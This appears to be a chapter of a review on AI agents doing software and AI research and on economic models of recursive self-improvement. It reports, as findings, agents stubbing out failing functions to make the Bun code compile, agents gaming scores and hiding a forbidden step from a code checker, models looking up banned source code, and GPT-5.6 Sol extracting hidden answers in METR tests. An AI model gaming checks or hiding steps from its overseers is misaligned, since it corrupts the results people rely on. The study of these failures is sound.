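*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and many of Bun's bugs came from memory released too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner, who had written Bun in Zig, estimated that translating its 535,496 lines would take three engineers about a year. In May 2026, agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

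The agents worked from the old program's source code, translating its 1,448 files one by one and keeping the existing design. The old program's tests served as the evaluator. They are written in TypeScript and check only what Bun does, so they worked unchanged on the new version. On one platform, 60,624 tests make about 1.4 million separate checks. The project resembles setting B, except that the main aim was to make the program more reliable rather than faster.

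Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the procedure on three files. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

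Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, just as AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes passed a faulty evaluator. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and he checked that the tests were really running before he accepted the new version.

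The tests still missed at least 19 new bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert(f())` always runs `f`, but Rust's compiler leaves `debug_assert!(f())` out of the version that users receive. One such function updated a list of files, so the update ran in the developers' version but not in the released one.

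Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. After building the same project 2,000 times, it used 609 MB of memory, compared with 6,745 MB for the old version. About 4% of the new code is in sections where Rust's compiler doesn't fully check memory use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that people were using the new version by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

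The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner says the team would never have done the translation by hand. They would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time, so the work didn't save the company three years of engineers' time.

### Rebuilding a program from a running copy

In two benchmarks from 2026, the agent receives a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read, together with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. CodeARC set a similar task with functions of at most 74 lines. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks made from open-source programs with a median length of 8,635 lines.

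Yang and colleagues tested nine models and counted a task as solved only if the model passed every hidden test. No model solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

The same model did much better on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of 25 programs that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. MirrorCode also requires a perfect score on every test. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

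| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the agent can see | None | About two-thirds, on average |
| Cost of Opus 4.7's work | $3.81 per task, on average | $251 for one 16,000-line program |
| Longest run | Limited to 6 hours | 19 days, for $2,600 |
| Tasks solved by Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

The programs differ too, so the two scores don't show how much each of these conditions matters. But the time limit probably wasn't the main obstacle in ProgramBench. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per task, although it could take up to 1,000 steps. It may have stopped early because it had no failing test to show that the work was unfinished.

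Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The range is so wide because nobody measured how long a person takes. The best rebuilt versions failed under the benchmark's rule because they passed only 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

The models had probably seen the original code of these programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't explain most of the results.

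Both benchmarks also have to stop agents from copying the answer. Epoch AI scores the new program where the original is absent, because an agent could otherwise submit a program that just calls the original. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but prohibited cheating, AI judges flagged three of the four models on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed with one another, so the true rates are uncertain.

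Tests of behaviour also don't measure how easy the new code is to maintain. Yang and colleagues found that models, unlike the original programmers, tended to put everything into one large file with long functions. Sumner's agents avoided this by copying a structure that his team already understood.

### Agents that train safer models

In these software projects, an existing program determined the right output. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a research task with only a score. The agents had to improve the alignment of small language models, meaning how closely the models' behavior matches what people intend. Each team worked on one of ten alignment failures.

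| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request hidden in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
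| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents shared their code and scores so they could build on one another's methods. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

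Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. Suppose three benchmarks start at 0.5 and rise to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55. The closed fractions are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The method's overall score is their geometric mean, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.32. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.5, the overall score would have been zero, whereas an ordinary average would have fallen only from 0.43 to 0.40. An agent therefore can't succeed by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

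For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, a far smaller increase in size than in Lion's case. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise, so the results depended on people having chosen several different tests of the same failure.

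### Twenty-eight researchers without a second try

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained the models. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

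The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, some of the agents' advantage is luck. For three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

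In a second, fairer experiment, the agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so a researcher's idea gave no measurable advantage once the agents could test and revise. However, all the agents had read the same survey of published work and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper.

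A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that approved their code. The monitor used Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cases.

Chen and colleagues also let a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spend about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of a stronger one, Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement extends beyond it. The method also works only on failures that someone has already noticed and measured.

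### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 questions that had no benchmark, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional money for graphics processors, and internet access.

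The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's other participants, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

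The agents tested their hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and gave up the most ambitious ones when they didn't work at once. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap", since another method could still work.

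The agents had sent their drafts for review to a separate copy of the model, which raised the same objection and did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. It identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

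Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as the missing evaluator and lead to quick progress. Their experiment can't show that one exists, because a reviewer that rejects two bad papers might also reject a good one. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents relied too heavily on its recommendations. Agents that optimised their papers for such a reviewer would probably learn to exploit its weaknesses.

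Human peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that a conference accepts. Kirgis and colleagues therefore consider such acceptances weak evidence that a system can do research reliably.

### How much two rejections show

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had worked for months, and nobody tested what a person could do in six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders had already argued that runaway self-improvement by AI was unlikely soon. This could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. They published the reviews so others can check their judgment.

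The unspent budgets make it less likely that the agents ran out of time. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, again ran experiments that were too small, and made no new contribution. The team couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic restricts that model's work on frontier AI research, or GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the study.

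Chen and colleagues' successful agents also used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast. One likely reason is that Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to improve. Another is that they had to produce work fit for a leading conference, while Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve a small model's benchmark results. Nobody assessed whether the methods in Chen and colleagues' study would have made a publishable paper.

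### Three time horizons for one model

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can run. METR estimates the horizon from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

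METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
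|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overestimates a model that couldn't have. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is also far longer than any task in the test. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

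METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

Even an exact time horizon would measure only part of what a research project requires. METR's tasks specify what the model should achieve, so they mostly test whether it can build something that works, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents could already do.

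### Measures of activity and measures of results

AI companies also report how much their models contribute to their own research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions. A language model judges whether each session succeeded, so the measure depends on that judge's reliability. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

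The amount of code agents write is easier to count, but it measures how much they did rather than how useful it was. In the Bun project, the agents had translated the whole program before any of it worked. The finished change added about a million lines, and it would have added about as many if the new version had been slower and less reliable. The memory measurements and fixed bugs are better evidence of how much the work helped users.

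Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a predefined score. If most of it is improving scores, agents like Chen and colleagues' could speed up the field considerably, even if they never write a paper that a conference would accept.

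## What algorithm discovery implies for forecasts of AI progress

An agent that speeds up AI research also speeds up the development of its successors. Better algorithms would make AI cheaper to train and run, so it could do more research, which would lead to still better algorithms. Anthropic says AI that can build itself could do enormous good, but might also increase the risk of people losing control of it.

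In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research may run short of something other than intelligence, such as computing power.

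### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose AI does a fraction s of research k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

In a ten-week project with three weeks of programming, the share of time spent programming, s, is 0.3. If AI programs 100 times as fast as a person, the three weeks shrink to 0.03 weeks, but the other seven remain. The project takes 7.03 weeks, so it is 1.42 times as fast. Instant programming would raise the speedup only to 1.43.

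| Share of the work sped up | Overall gain if k = 100 | Overall gain if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.42× | 1.43× |
| 90% | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 50× | 100× |

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mixture of tasks, done one after another. It overstates the gain if people must spend extra time checking the AI's work. It understates the gain if researchers change how they work, for instance by trying ten versions of an idea once programming takes almost no time. The share s can also grow as AI improves, but Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers suggest that s doesn't yet include much of the work that lacks an automatic evaluator.

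### What one discovery is worth

AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time can be expressed as days of ordinary progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training a language model. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 3.3 days.

The formula uses logarithms because savings multiply. Two savings of 1% leave 0.99 × 0.99 of the original amount, and about 109 of them would leave a third. So AlphaEvolve would need to find a similar saving about every three days to match the whole field's current pace.

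This calculation assumes that the saving applies to the entire cost of training, carries over to later models and doesn't overlap with other improvements. It also depends on the yearly rate, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for all stages of training together, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. If the higher estimate is right, AlphaEvolve's saving was worth only 1.6 days.

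The NanoGPT speedrun gives an idea of how much human work such savings take. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimates that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of work, but calls this estimate very uncertain. At that rate, a 33-fold gain, or about 350 compounding steps of 1%, would take about 5,600 hours, which is nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed.

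METR also let six AI models work on a highly optimised version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. Claude's 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test started from code with much more room for improvement.

### When progress speeds itself up

A small gain could still matter if it led to further gains. Economists study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Let A be the level of software and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is proportional to

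R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make software grow 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once software is four times as good.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If λ = 0.7, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15% when β = 0.5 (r = 1.4) and lowers it by 19% when β = 1 (r = 0.7).

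Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the two outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in one case, and 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, growing 1.5 times | Months |
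|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

When the number of papers triples, r is about 0.63 and progress slows. When it grows by a factor of 1.5, r is about 1.7 and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The doubling times then add up to eight months, after which the model predicts infinite progress. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how far above human researchers those limits are.

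Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Five doublings then take about 300 days and make software 32 times as good.

On the other hand, progress may be slower than the model predicts even if r is high. With r = 3, if the first doubling took a month, the next three would take 19 days, 12 days and fewer than 8 days. Pretraining the largest models takes months, so at that pace most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't require pretraining. Eth and Davidson suggest that these could include better prompts, shorter rounds of further training and better software around the model.

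### Estimates from human research

Nobody has seen a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did the research. If software improves at a steady rate g while research effort grows at a steady rate h, then R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant. This requires λh = βg, so r = λ/β = g/h.

Eth and Davidson apply this to algorithms in general. They cite a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets, and estimate from employment and degree figures that the number of people doing such work grew by about 7% a year. This gives r = 4, which they regard as especially unreliable. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises more detailed estimates for several fields, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds one for language models.

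| Field | Central estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | Epoch AI |

Most of these values are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so progress there could be slowing or accelerating. Epoch AI notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare, and Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models.

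Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4, because the figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the periods studied and some of the progress may have depended on that growth.

### Copies and abilities

Better software can also do things that earlier software couldn't do at any price. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model ignores this difference and so implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

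Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can run, and capability determines which tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, research can go no faster than people finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers have to cover more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and progress accelerates only if both versions exceed 1.

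Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed to run a model at a given performance level falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also fits a power law to the lengths of METR's tasks. Under this fit, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold. But METR's tasks have clear goals. If the remaining human work consists mostly of choosing goals, each doubling may automate much less than 60% of it.

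Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The result depended most on how fast efficiency grew. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it accelerated in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

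### When computing power is scarce

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. The search for Lion used about 3,000 chip-days, and a thousand more AI researchers couldn't have run it faster without more chips.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L in a standard economic formula:

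F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is effective research effort, and γ sets the weight of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

F = 2/(1/K + 1/L).

If K and L both start at 1, F is also 1. As L grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and F approaches 2, so unlimited research labour at most doubles the output of a laboratory that gets no more chips. When σ is above 1, output has no such ceiling.

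| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

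They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by using much more compute per employee. The four companies did, which gave an estimate of σ = 2.58.

But the size of a useful experiment may grow with the size of the best models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to full scale. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, because the models grew faster than the price of computation fell. With this measure, the estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

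The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. If this ratio changed much over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it shouldn't have changed so much when the researchers accounted for model size.

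Eth and Davidson give reasons to expect a higher σ. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch more mistakes before starting one. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. However, if the companies keep using better algorithms to train more capable models, a full-scale experiment won't need less computation, and predictions from small models help only to the extent that those models behave like large ones.

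### Where past efficiency came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested whether algorithmic improvements depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated that training a language model to the same performance took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues removed inventions from a small transformer one at a time to find which were responsible for the reduction.

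Most of the inventions had little effect. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because their effects overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements outside the experiments still left the total below 100-fold.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Because its advantage grew with scale, they extrapolated it to the computing budgets of 2023.

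| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7× |
| Improvements whose effect doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360× |

The first two sources account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining difference from 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which may come from better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small inventions. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so 352 is a rough figure. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which another estimate equates to using ten times as much pretraining compute.

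If much of the gain came from using the same inventions at larger scales, the usual measures of progress can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains one type of transformer with more computation each year. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. An estimate of r based on the LSTM comparison would include growth that stops when the supply of chips stops growing.

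The results also matter for systems that search on small models, because the benefit of a change can shrink or grow with scale. Lion and Muon lost much of their advantage as language models grew. Rebalancing model size and training data made little difference in small models, so a search limited to them would have had little reason to adopt that change.

A small test can reject a method that would be better at scale. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one on a small model, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. It would match the old method at ten times the computation and be 32 times as efficient at a million times the computation. The search for Lion would have discarded it, because programs had to win on small models before they were tested on larger ones.

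More AI researchers could propose more methods like this, but they would need large experiments to recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on computing power to slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from the relation between computation and scores that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. They also assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r = 1. The loop then sustains itself only if the extra 6.5 points multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of about 15% per point.

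Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear positive effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a 12-fold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even doubling productivity over 16 points is only 4% per point, and engineering is just one part of research.

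The threshold is equally uncertain. The highest estimate they list is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point. That is below the 9% based on the engineers' estimate but above the 4% based on METR's survey. The calculation therefore supports their conclusion that progress isn't yet sustaining itself, but not by a safe margin.

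The gain per point is probably also rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Removing that process's cost entirely would make training twice as efficient, and the acceleration would then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in the systems that AlphaEvolve improved.

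*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such gains to low-hanging fruit. On this view, an AI model finds the improvements within its ability, then has diminishing returns until a more capable model arrives. AI's contribution would therefore come in jumps, and a large gain soon after a model's release would be a poor guide to progress over the following year.

### The premise that divides forecasters

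In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

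The two forecasts are compatible because they answer different questions. AI could do all the research that people do now, and r could still be 0.7. The 2025 forecasts predate most of the evidence about coding agents, so the same forecasters might give higher numbers today.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, self-improving AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Tadepalli lists the group among those in whose models enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Gundlach and colleagues criticise *AI 2027* for a different assumption, that efficiency keeps growing smoothly whatever happens to computing power. Their results suggest that progress would slow without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues find no self-sustaining acceleration yet but don't rule one out in the near future.

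All of these forecasters accept that AI is getting better at research. They disagree most about how much additional research labour can achieve without a matching increase in computing power. If it can replace large experiments, the higher estimates of r apply and automation could lead to explosive progress. Otherwise, progress will keep depending on the supply of chips, which has its own limits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

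An experiment could test this premise directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much research labour and computing power each team gets, with AI doing some of the work to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

However, doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to distinguish the two cases. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, doubling raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and managers would struggle to judge that difference by intuition. An experiment with ten times the researchers would distinguish the cases much better, because output would be 1.8 times as high in the first case and 4.6 times as high in the second.
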